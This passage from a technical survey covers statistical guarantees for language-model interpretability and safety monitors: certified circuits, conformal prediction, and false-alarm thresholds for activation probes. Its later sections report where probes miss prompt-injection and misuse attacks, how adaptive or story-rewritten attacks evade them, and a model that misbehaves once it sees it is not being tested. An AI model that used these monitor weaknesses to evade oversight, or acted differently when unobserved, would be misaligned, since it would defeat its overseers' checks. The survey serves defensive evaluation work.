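The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset. Suppose that someone adds, removes or replaces r examples. The edits have no effect on a search that happens to delete all of them, which has probability d^r. They can therefore change a component's share of the vote by at most 1 − d^r, and the majority cannot flip if

τ − (1 − d^r) ≥ 1/2.

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, and set the chance that sampling error produces a wrong certificate at 0.1%. One edit can lower a component's share from 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, so the majority still supports the component, but two edits could lower its share to 0.31.

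This preserves the majority vote but not necessarily the circuit. A component with 55% support on the edited dataset would no longer exceed τ, so the method would leave it out. The proof therefore doesn't establish the theorem's claim that the decision itself stays the same.

For GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues report guarantees against 8 to 59 edits to datasets of 100 prompts. The guarantee against 59 edits requires deleting each prompt with probability d = 0.99. Each search therefore uses one prompt on average, and about 37% of the random deletions would leave no prompts.

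The certified circuits were also smaller than ordinary ones. On three language tasks, they had 38–75% fewer connections and were still 100% accurate on new prompts of the same kind. For an image classifier, ResNet-101, certification raised the circuit's accuracy from 83% to 95% and roughly halved its size. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits were 94% accurate, compared with 7% for the full network.

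The ImageNet-A result is weak evidence that the circuits describe the network. Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles, whereas a circuit that behaved exactly like the network would score 7%.

Stability also doesn't make a mechanism true. If every crocodile photograph in the dataset showed water, a water detector could win nearly every vote, and editing one photograph would not remove it from the circuit. Anani and colleagues warn against reading certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour. The proofs of Hadad and colleagues instead keep the circuit fixed and vary the input.

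### Estimating a quantity and choosing it

Asiaee distinguishes between estimation, measuring a stated causal quantity from limited data, and identification, which concerns whether the explanation captures the causal structure of interest. More runs help only with estimation. In the logic task of Li and colleagues, a million more swaps would have given a very precise estimate of the 78% figure, but finding what was wrong with the explanation required analyzing which swaps failed.

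In the running example, 64 runs would be enough, if all of them succeeded, to certify that a chosen change to the harm feature switches off refusal at least 90% of the time, even if the developer monitored the results constantly. Choosing the change is harder than estimating its effect. Yeo and colleagues multiplied the strengths of harm features by −3, although an ordinary SAE never produces negative strengths. Copying the strengths from a harmless prompt would be closer to what the model encounters in use, but the result could still depend on which harmless prompts the developer chose.

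Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, from weak to strong. If the claim holds for all of them, the choice of distribution matters less. If it holds only for weak interventions, as with the digit networks, the developer has to decide whether weak interventions resemble the changes that a user or an attacker could cause by rewording a prompt.

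## Conformal prediction from internal activations

A developer who predicts the strength of the refusal feature from that of the harm feature needs to know how far off the prediction could be. Conformal prediction puts an interval around each prediction and guarantees its coverage, the probability that the interval contains the true value. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction in the 1990s, as *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) recounts. The method works with any prediction rule, even an inaccurate one.

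### From harm strength to a range of refusal strengths

Split conformal prediction uses one set of data to fit the prediction rule and another to measure its errors. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe four steps. For the running example, they are:

1. Fit a rule f that predicts refusal strength b from harm strength a. Suppose the rule is f(a) = a/2.
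2. On n fresh calibration prompts, calculate each error, |b − f(a)|.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and let q be the kth, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up if necessary, and α is the largest miss rate allowed.
4. For a new prompt, predict that refusal strength lies between f(a) − q and f(a) + q.

With 999 calibration prompts and α = 0.01, k is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so the half-width q is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 0.5, a harm strength of 3.6 gives a range from 1.3 to 2.3.

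The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. If the prompts are exchangeable and no errors tie, the new prompt's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions when sorted together with the 999 calibration errors. If it is among the first 990, at most 989 calibration errors are smaller, so it is less than q and the interval contains the true refusal strength. If it is among the last ten, at least 990 calibration errors are smaller, so it is greater than q and the interval misses. Coverage is exactly 990/1,000, or 99%. In general, coverage without ties is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α, and ties can only raise coverage.

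The proof does not require f to be accurate. A rule that predicted refusal strength from the length of the prompt would also have 99% coverage, probably with a much wider interval. Coverage is therefore not evidence that two features are related, but a narrower interval can be. If always predicting the average refusal strength requires a half-width of 2, and using harm strength reduces it to 0.5, then harm strength carries information about refusal.

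The same argument can produce an implication. Suppose a developer collects 999 prompts on which the harm feature is active and sets the refusal threshold t_B at the tenth smallest refusal strength among them. A new prompt of this kind then has a 1% chance of falling below t_B. Unlike the binomial bounds, which test a threshold fixed in advance, this method finds a threshold that meets a chosen rate. But if the refusal feature stays near zero on 2% of these prompts, t_B will probably be near zero too, and the implication may be useless.

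Small values of α require many calibration prompts. If α is below 1/(n + 1), then (1 − α)(n + 1) is more than n, and rounding up gives k = n + 1. There are only n errors to choose from, so the half-width has to be infinite. With 999 prompts, this happens for any α below 0.001, and a miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 prompts. The same limit applies to a test in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) of whether a language model has memorised a passage. The test compares the passage with N similar ones that were not in the training data, and it can never give a positive result if the allowed false-positive rate is below 1/(N + 1).

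### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

The 99% figure is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new prompts. But the developer draws only one calibration set and keeps the resulting q, so they need to know how often that q is large enough on new prompts.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for independent prompts and continuous errors, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, here Beta(990, 10). This holds because each error's percentile in the true distribution of errors is uniform between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 990th smallest of 999 such percentiles.

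This distribution has a mean of 99% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Coverage falls below 99% in about 46% of draws and below 98.4% in about 5%. The Clopper–Pearson bound agrees with the second figure, because nine calibration errors are larger than q, and nine violations in 999 trials give an upper bound of about 1.6% on the violation rate at 95% confidence. A developer who wants to be 95% confident that coverage is at least 99% can use the 995th smallest error instead of the 990th.

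This stronger claim requires independent prompts, not just exchangeable ones, and separate data for fitting and calibration. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both purposes, refitting the rule for each candidate value of the new refusal strength. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, given enough data, full conformal prediction has zero coverage on about a fraction α of datasets and full coverage on nearly all the others. Average coverage is still at least 1 − α. Their score is deliberately contrived, and practical scores may behave well, but the average guarantee alone does not rule out this kind of failure.

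### Coverage where the harm feature is active

Average coverage has the same weakness as the overall violation rate. Because the harm feature is active on only one prompt in 10,000, an interval with 99% coverage could miss on all such prompts. This could easily happen if the prediction rule works well on ordinary prompts, where both features are weak, and badly on harmful ones. The calibration set is unlikely to reveal the problem, because 999 random prompts usually include no prompt that activates the harm feature.

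Calibrating separately on prompts where the harm feature is active fixes this. The rank argument then applies within that group, so the 99% coverage guarantee does too. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. For α = 0.01, a finite interval requires at least 99 such prompts, and finding them takes about a million random prompts. With only 99, q is the largest error and coverage is less predictable, falling below 97% for one calibration set in twenty. Collecting 999 takes about ten million random prompts. Calibrating separately on each of 50 equally common topics within the harmful prompts would take 50 times as many random prompts to get the same number per topic.

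Ideally, coverage would be 99% for each individual prompt. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this is possible when inputs take only a few values and each is common in the data. But when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee it for every distribution without returning intervals that are infinitely long on average.

To see why, suppose a method returns a finite interval for a prompt x. The calibration set almost certainly contains neither x nor anything extremely close to it, so the data would look the same if the refusal strength at x were far outside the interval. A method that must work for every distribution has to allow for that possibility. Prompts are strings of text, so they do not strictly vary continuously, but most long prompts occur only once, and calibrating each prompt separately would take 99 copies of it. A developer could instead assume that similar prompts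 have similar errors, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

### Scoring answers with hidden layers

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used hidden layers to build conformal sets of answers to questions. For each question, they sampled between 10 and 50 replies from a language model and grouped those that gave the same answer. They then measured how much the question helped the model predict each reply. At each layer, they converted the activations into next-token probabilities, once with the question in the prompt and once without it, and calculated

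I = H(without the question) − H(with the question),

where H is the average negative log probability of the reply's tokens. They added up I over all layers, rescaled the totals to between 0 and 1 for each question, and averaged them over replies with the same answer. An answer's reliability is the mean of this number and the share of replies that gave the answer.

The conformal score of a calibration question is 1 minus the reliability of its best acceptable answer, or infinity if no sampled answer was acceptable. For a new question, the set contains every sampled answer whose reliability is high enough. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the set includes an acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − α. But if 15% of questions have no acceptable sampled answer, the miss rate cannot be much below 15%.

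Wang and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Vicuna-13B. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions that mostly have ten options, they allowed miss rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The actual rates averaged 8.7%, 16.9% and 23.7%. The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B on three other datasets, with an allowed miss rate of 30%. Each cell gives the miss rate and the average number of answers in a set. SConU-Pro is an earlier conformal method that relies on the model's outputs.

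| Dataset | Entropy-based score | SConU-Pro | Layer-wise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, medical exams | 24.6%, 1.84 | 23.2%, 1.70 | 22.6%, 1.63 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 22.9%, 2.46 | 21.5%, 2.30 | 19.2%, 1.98 |
| CoQA, questions in conversations | 23.8%, 2.58 | 22.3%, 2.42 | 22.6%, 2.09 |

The layer-wise score produced sets about 14% smaller than SConU-Pro's on TriviaQA and CoQA, and 4% smaller on MedMCQA. The gains were clearest when calibration and test questions came from different subjects, in which case the coverage guarantee no longer applies. All the methods missed the correct answer less often than allowed. If no scores tied, split conformal prediction would miss at almost exactly the allowed rate, so ties or some departure from the standard procedure probably explain the gap.

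The coverage guarantee would still hold if random numbers replaced the layer-wise score, though the prediction sets would be larger. The guarantee therefore concerns the answers and does not establish how internal features relate to one another.

### Predicting refusal before the reply begins

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) studied a relation closer to the running example. Linear probes were trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18 of 32, to predict what the model would do after writing out its reasoning. When a probe was confident, the system used its prediction and skipped generating the reply. On 27 text-classification datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

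A probe also predicted whether the model would refuse malicious and harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, when the model was instructed to refuse the malicious ones. The probe was confident on 83% of the prompts, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. On two datasets that included unanswerable questions, it was confident about whether the model would decline to answer on 44% and 15% of the questions. Probes did little better than chance at predicting whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong.

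Ashok and May's procedure doesn't provide the provable guarantee from conformal prediction that they claim for these predictions. They choose the lowest confidence threshold at which the probe is right on at least 90% of the confident validation examples. This doesn't account for sampling error or for the number of thresholds tried. When they predicted whether replies would follow a required format, accuracy on confident predictions fell to 84% on one dataset, below the 90% target.

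Standard conformal coverage would not bound the error rate among a probe's confident predictions, because it averages over all prompts. If a probe is confident on only 15% of prompts, an error rate of 10% over all prompts would allow two thirds of its confident predictions to be wrong. To get a valid bound on how often the internal reading fails to predict refusal, a developer could fix the confidence threshold first and then apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to fresh prompts on which the probe is confident.

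### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the method from misses to any loss between 0 and 1. It adjusts a setting λ that makes the system more cautious, such as the confidence required before answering, and assumes that more caution never increases the loss. The developer chooses the least cautious λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration example i. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new example. If the examples are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new one is then at most α. With 999 examples and α = 0.01, the calibration losses can add up to at most 9. If every loss is 0 or 1, this is the same as allowing nine errors larger than q. In the running example, λ could be the half-width, and the loss could be how far refusal strength falls below the interval, capped at 1. Small shortfalls would then count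 less than complete failures.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that used risk control to bound the probability that a model both answers and is wrong. This guarantee can be weak when the model declines most questions. For example, if the probability is 1% but the model answers only 2% of questions, half its answers are wrong.

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) instead bounds both the average loss on accepted inputs and the share of inputs accepted. The certificate remains valid when the developer chooses an acceptance threshold and an output threshold from a fixed grid after looking at the results. Yu and Liu tested it only on image tasks. On one dataset, the share of inputs that the system could accept with a certificate was 22 percentage points higher than with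 a Hoeffding-based method, but on another there was no gain.

This approach would suit the running example. Suppose an input is "accepted" when the harm feature is active, and the loss is 1 when the refusal feature is inactive and 0 otherwise. The average loss on accepted inputs is then exactly the conditional violation rate. With the certificate, a developer could tune both thresholds on the same data and still have a valid bound.

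#### When certification is impossible

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, asks when any such method can succeed. Let μ be a model's average loss if it answers everything, and let p be the share of inputs it answers. If the average loss on those answers is at most α, they contribute at most αp to μ. The unanswered inputs contribute at most 1 − p, because no loss exceeds 1. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives

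share left unanswered ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

For example, a 72-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 0.24 when extracting names from news text. To reach an average loss of 0.10 on the inputs it answers, it must decline at least 15.6% of all inputs. A 3-billion-parameter model with a loss of 0.42 must decline at least 35.6%. More calibration data cannot lower these minimums, and achieving them requires a confidence score that ranks the model's mistakes perfectly.

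Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, using six open-weight models. With targets of at most 20%, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 combinations, a bound that uses the variance of the losses certified 72, and a betting method certified 80, or 11%. The betting method certified 72 of the 88 combinations where losses varied little, but only 8 of the other 628. Across five random splits of the data, only one of its 409 certificates failed on test data.

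Looser targets helped somewhat, but even with an allowed loss of 40%, the best bound certified only 28% of name-extraction combinations and 13% of question-answering ones. Kotte also proves that if inputs can change arbitrarily and the developer learns the loss only on answers the system gives, no method that sometimes answers can guarantee the target.

The minimum applies to feature relations too. Suppose the refusal feature is inactive on 40% of prompts where the harm feature is active, and the developer wants to claim a rate of at most 10%. The claim must exclude at least a third of those prompts, and the excluded prompts may include the most dangerous ones.

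### Guarantees about the relation itself

None of these language-model studies guarantees a relation between two internal features. Wang and colleagues use activations to choose answers, and their guarantee covers only the answers. Kotte computes confidence scores from outputs. Ashok and May relate activations to behaviour, but without a valid bound.

Other conformal methods use internal features to give guarantees about a model's output. *Predictive Inference with Feature Conformal Prediction* (Teng, Wen and colleagues, 2022) calibrates errors in a network's feature space to get better prediction sets for its output. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares an image's predicted concepts with a typical pattern for each class, but its guarantee covers only the class. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*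 (2025) uses a non-conformal method to give a guarantee about the relation between a single neuron and its label. It repeats the labelling on resampled data to build a set of concepts that probably includes the right one.

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2026) has the closest conformal result. It studies models that first predict concepts and then use a logical rule to infer a label, such as a model that reads two handwritten digits and adds them. The method builds one conformal set for the digits and another for the sum, then removes anything in either set that is inconsistent with the other. Suppose the sets are {(7, 5), (4, 6)} and {11, 12}. The method removes (4, 6) because 10 is not among the sums, and 11 because neither pair adds up to it. This leaves (7, 5) and 12.

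If the concept set misses the truth with probability at most β, the label set misses it with probability at most α, and the rule is correct, then each revised set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α − β, which is 80% when α and β are both 10%. The next table compares the method with an earlier one that revises only the labels.

| Dataset | Concept combinations per set, earlier method | After full revision | Concept coverage, earlier method | After full revision |
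|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.3 | 2.9 | 91% | 83% |
| RIVAL-10 photographs | 6.3 | 5.9 | 92% | 84% |
| Restaurant reviews | 75.1 | 53.5 | 90% | 83% |
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 12.1 | 100% | 90% |

A faulty rule weakens the guarantee. In RIVAL-10, some pairs of classes, such as dogs and horses, have the same listed attributes, so even the correct attributes identify the class only 80% of the time. The guaranteed label coverage falls to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 62%, although the observed coverage was 89%.

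This method guarantees a relation between concepts and labels by deleting every combination that breaks the rule. The guarantee would hold even if the network's internal concepts were badly wrong, though the sets would be larger. The method therefore cannot show that a model has learned to connect harm with refusal. Bortolotti and colleagues tested it only on models with a built-in layer of named concepts, not on features found in a language model's activations.

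No one appears to have published a conformal guarantee for predicting one feature inside a language model from another. Such a guarantee would be easier to calculate than one for the model's answers, because the developer can read the true refusal strength directly and doesn't need anyone to judge whether two replies mean the same thing. But being able to read the refusal strength directly also makes predicting it less useful for any single prompt.

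The interval is more useful for detecting prompts on which the usual relation fails. *Data-SUITE* (2022) takes this approach with tabular data. It predicts each column from a compressed representation of the row, puts a conformal interval around the prediction, and uses the intervals to identify rows whose values are inconsistent with each other.

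## Setting alarm thresholds on activation probes

In practice, internal features are most often used as alarms. A probe scores each request, or each step of an agent's work, and when the score passes a threshold t, the system blocks the reply, runs a slower check or alerts a person. The alarm relies on two relations: harmless inputs should score at or below t, and harmful inputs should score above it. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that score above t, and the detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that do.

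When harmful prompts are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate means that most alarms are false. Suppose 100 of every million prompts are harmful and the probe detects 93 of them. A false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 50,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.05% would produce about 500.

### Why a good ranking is not enough

Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

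AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that raise too many false alarms to be usable. Two invented probes, P and Q, illustrate the problem. With P, 10% of harmless inputs score above every harmful input, and the other 90% score below every harmful input. Its AUROC is 0.90, but any threshold that catches a harmful input also flags at least 10% of harmless ones. If the developer can tolerate flagging only 5% of harmless inputs, P can't detect any harmful ones. With Q, 80% of harmful inputs score above every harmless input, and the rest score below them all. Its AUROC is only 0.80, but it can detect 80% of harmful inputs with no false alarms.

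### A threshold from ranked harmless scores

Suppose the developer wants a false-alarm rate of at most α, with confidence 1−δ, and has scores for m independent harmless cases that played no part in training the probe. The most cautious rule sets t at the highest of these scores and raises an alarm only above it. The true false-alarm rate then exceeds α only if all m cases happened to miss the top fraction α of harmless scores, which has probability (1 − α)^m. Keeping this probability at or below δ requires

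m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, certifying a threshold requires at least 29 harmless cases for a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate, 59 for a 5% limit, 299 for a 1% limit (as in the zero-failure bound), and 5,990 for a 0.05% limit. With fewer cases, this method can't certify any threshold, and the developer has to collect more data or accept a looser limit.

More cases allow a lower threshold, which detects more. If t is the rth highest harmless score, the true rate exceeds α only if fewer than r of the m cases fell in the top fraction α. The developer therefore uses the largest r for which

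Σ (m choose i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(m−i) ≤ δ, summing from i = 0 to r − 1.

With 100 cases and 95% confidence, r is 2 for a 5% limit and 5 for a 10% limit. A threshold that five of the 100 cases exceed would be too lenient for a 5% limit, because the true rate would be above 5% for about 62% of calibration sets. Conformal risk control would limit the rate only on average over calibration sets. Tied scores make the order-statistic rule more cautious but don't invalidate it.

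Gao (2026) applies this rule to language-model agents in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, and notes that statisticians already used it for other classifiers. The certificate doesn't cover detection, so a threshold can meet its false-alarm limit and still miss every attack. A developer who cares more about missed attacks can set a limit on those instead, then minimize false alarms. Jawad and colleagues do this with guardrail instructions. They choose the one that lets through the most harmless requests while meeting the limit on missed attacks, and return none if no instruction meets it.

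### Steps, attempts and tasks

An agent may take many steps on one task, and each gives the probe another chance to raise a false alarm. If each step has a false-alarm rate p and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each step sets off the alarm with probability p = 5%, independently of the others, the chance that a task sets it off at least once is 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. Without independence, the per-step rate only narrows the ten-step chance to between 5%, if the same tasks set off the alarm at every step, and 50%, if no task sets it off twice.

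Before setting the threshold, the developer has to choose what counts as one case. If a false alarm interrupts a whole task, each task should be one case. Each harmless calibration task then gets one score, the highest score among its steps, and the developer ranks these task scores. This method needs no assumption about how steps within a task depend on each other, but 59 tasks of ten steps count as 59 cases, not 590.

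### Four settings, tested at fixed thresholds

Gao's audit asked whether monitors with good AUROCs also give usable alarms. It covered four prediction problems:

- whether an input describes a high-stakes situation;
- whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, judged before the reply begins;
- whether an agent running Qwen2.5-7B will carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, using the AgentDojo benchmark;
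- whether a web agent will fail a task in customer-management software, using ST-WebAgentBench.

For each problem, Gao compared three monitors. One used only visible information, mostly text, another was an activation probe, and the third combined the two. Gao set thresholds on separate calibration data to keep the false-alarm rate to at most 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and kept them fixed for the test. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the false-alarm rate, then the detection rate.

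| Problem | Harmless calibration cases | Monitor | AUROC | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | Visible information | 0.940 | 0.3%, 37.7% | 5.0%, 66.6% |
| | | Joint | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| Refusal | 372 | Visible information | 0.899 | 4.7%, 61.3% | 11.8%, 74.1% |
| | | Joint | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| Hidden instructions | 100 | Visible information | 0.786 | 2.7%, 5.3% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
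| | | Joint | 0.799 | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| Web tasks | 23 | Visible information | 0.850 | no threshold | no threshold |
| | | Joint | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

#### Where activations helped

At the 5% limit, adding activations improved detection of high-stakes inputs by 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43) and of refusals by 11 points (8 to 14). At the 10% limit, the gains were 8 and 4 points, and the interval for high-stakes inputs included zero. About a fifth of the refusal test requests also appeared in the training data, but the refusal gain at the 5% limit was still 8 points without them.

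The model computes its activations from the text it reads, so they can't contain information about the outcome that the full text lacks. The gains show that these probes used the information better than the particular text-based monitors in the comparison. For high-stakes inputs, the text-based monitor used only the wording, and a stronger one might perform as well as the probe.

Neither joint monitor reached the 80% detection that Gao required at both limits. The 80% requirement is a judgment call, and a developer might accept 72% from a probe that uses almost no compute.

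Gao also retrained the refusal probe to perform well at low false-alarm rates. At the 10% false-alarm limit, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%, even though AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. Selecting the probe by AUROC would therefore have picked the one that performed worse at this limit. The result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test results. A version retrained for the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

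#### Hidden instructions

In the AgentDojo test, the agent attempted each case ten times, and results were counted per case. A case counted as a false alarm if at least one safe attempt triggered an alarm, and as a detection if at least one unsafe attempt did. Many cases had both safe and unsafe attempts.

A probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922. It detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt at the threshold for the 5% limit, and four at the threshold for the 10% limit. If the cases are independent, detecting none of 38 implies a true detection rate of at most 7.6%, at 95% confidence. A reader who saw only the AUROC would probably expect a useful alarm, although the comparison is slightly unfair to the probe because the AUROC is computed over single attempts and the detection rate over whole cases.

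Gao's main probe, which read only the last token of the request, had the opposite problem. Its threshold for the 10% limit produced false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). The visible-information and joint monitors each produced 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms from the probe would have been only 0.17%. The visible-information monitor, which doesn't use activations, did no better, so the likely cause is a difference between the calibration and test tasks rather than a weakness specific to activations.

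The choice of unit also changed the results greatly. When Gao counted only one attempt per case and reset the threshold, the visible-information monitor detected 36% of unsafe cases at the 5% limit, compared with 5% when counting ten attempts. The 36% came from the best of the ten possible choices of attempt. Six choices left too few harmless cases to set a threshold, and the worst of the other four detected 5%.

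Results also differed between kinds of task, which the average does not show. At the 5% limit, every detection came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, as did both false alarms from the visible-information monitor. That monitor's false-alarm rate was 14.3% on Slack tasks and 2.7% overall.

#### Too few cases for a threshold

The web-task monitors had respectable AUROCs, but the calibration data contained only 23 independent harmless task templates. Limiting the false-alarm rate to 10% at 95% confidence requires at least 29, and the lowest limit that 23 can support is 12.2%. Gao therefore set no threshold. Without one, the monitors never raise an alarm, and Gao rightly does not count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success. The test data contained 2,237 scored browser actions, so a developer who counted actions instead of templates could easily have missed the shortage.

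The audit shows that an alarm with an AUROC above 0.9 can still detect nothing at the chosen threshold. It can't show how often activation monitors fail, because these four problems are not a random sample of monitoring tasks and the AgentDojo test had two fewer unsafe cases than Gao had planned.

### Error rates of probes built for production

Laboratories have reported error rates for much larger models, but they measured different things.

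*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. A linear probe scores every exchange, and the system sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier, then combines the two scores. In 2025, Anthropic had found that linear probes performed about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, and worked well as this kind of first stage.

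Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of production traffic without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which is acceptable because escalation only triggers a second check. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure includes correct flags as well as false alarms, so if nearly all queries were harmless, the false-alarm rate that month was at most about 0.05%. Establishing this limit didn't require labeling any traffic. It is less clear how much the system improved on the previous generation, because earlier work reported a rate of 0.38% for that generation and *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists 0.073%.

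Labelled test sets give both error rates, but only for the kinds of prompt they contain. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes for cyber-attack requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. The weights reflect how serious each kind of error is, but this method doesn't guarantee a limit on either error rate.

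The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions and 11.5% of harmless conversations that resembled a gradual attack. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns. They deliberately made the test sets different from the training and validation data. Their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini, but these error rates are not those of the deployed probes.

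The same threshold can also give very different false-alarm rates on different traffic. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. They measured false alarms per agent session and chose a threshold that flagged at most 5% of 3,846 harmless validation sessions. To be 95% confident that the true rate was at most 5%, they would have needed a threshold that flagged only about 4.4% of those sessions, even if the sessions were all independent. The table shows the results on other data.

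| Test data | Harmless sessions flagged | Harmful sessions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 5.4% | 94.1% |
| – Synthetic attacks | 2.5% | 97.8% |
| – Deployment data | 6.9% | 92.5% |
| – Data from Handshake, a vendor | 9.6% | 98.1% |
| – Data from Gray Swan, a vendor | 19.3% | 89.8% |
| Separate set of real coding sessions | 0.6% | none included |

The overall rate of 5.4% is within sampling error of the 5% target. The 19.3% rate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, but the difference between deployment data and ordinary coding sessions is much larger than chance would explain. Reporting only the overall rate would greatly overstate how often coders are interrupted and understate how often interruptions occur in the deployment data.

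Alfano and colleagues also used a language model to label shorter stretches within each session. The probe detected 93.1% of the stretches labelled harmful. It flagged 0.8% of the stretches labelled harmless in entirely harmless sessions, but 21% of those in sessions that also contained harm. Some of these flags may be correct, since a manual check found that many of the flagged stretches seemed harmful. Labelling errors affect both the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

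#### Attacks that adapt

Detection rates on recorded attacks may not hold for attackers who adapt to the probe. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had developed against Beam without the probe. Adding the probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack still went unflagged, and an attacker who found it could repeat it. Kramár and colleagues had another model rewrite attacks as stories, and their selected probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks.

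Cunningham and colleagues let people attack the complete system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as a method that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This is encouraging evidence about how much work an attack takes. However, a binomial bound computed from the 198,000 attempts would be meaningless, because the attackers chose each attempt in light of earlier ones and anyone who learned the successful method could reuse it.

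## Estimating failures too rare to sample

A developer who sees no failures in n trials can only rule out failure rates above about 3/n, so most tests are too small to rule out a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs. Low-probability estimation is an attempt to estimate, without a guarantee, how often an event happens using far fewer runs than it would take to see the event once.

### Rare tokens in small transformers

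Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the problem for any model, any formally specified input distribution D and any yes-or-no property of the output. In their tests, the property was that the model outputs a particular token t:

p = P(the logit of t is higher than every other logit), with x drawn from D.

A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token. These models always output the token with the highest logit, so only the input is random.

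Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two or four layers and eight input distributions that draw each token independently, such as random hexadecimal strings or random pieces of Spanish words. They ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution to get reference probabilities, then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only about 2¹⁶ runs (65,536), too few to expect even one example of any target.

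Rare outputs matter partly because they can become common when the inputs change. For example, a model might behave well except when it recognises that it is no longer being tested. Wu and Hilton suggest designing a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it.

### Importance sampling over inputs

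Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, Q, that makes the event more common, and then corrects for the change:

p = average of [1 if the event occurs, otherwise 0] × D(x)/Q(x), with x drawn from Q.

Suppose Q makes the triggering inputs 100,000 times as likely as D does. If 100 of 1,000 draws from Q trigger the event, each of those 100 gets a weight of 1/100,000, and the estimated probability under D is 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000, or 10⁻⁶.

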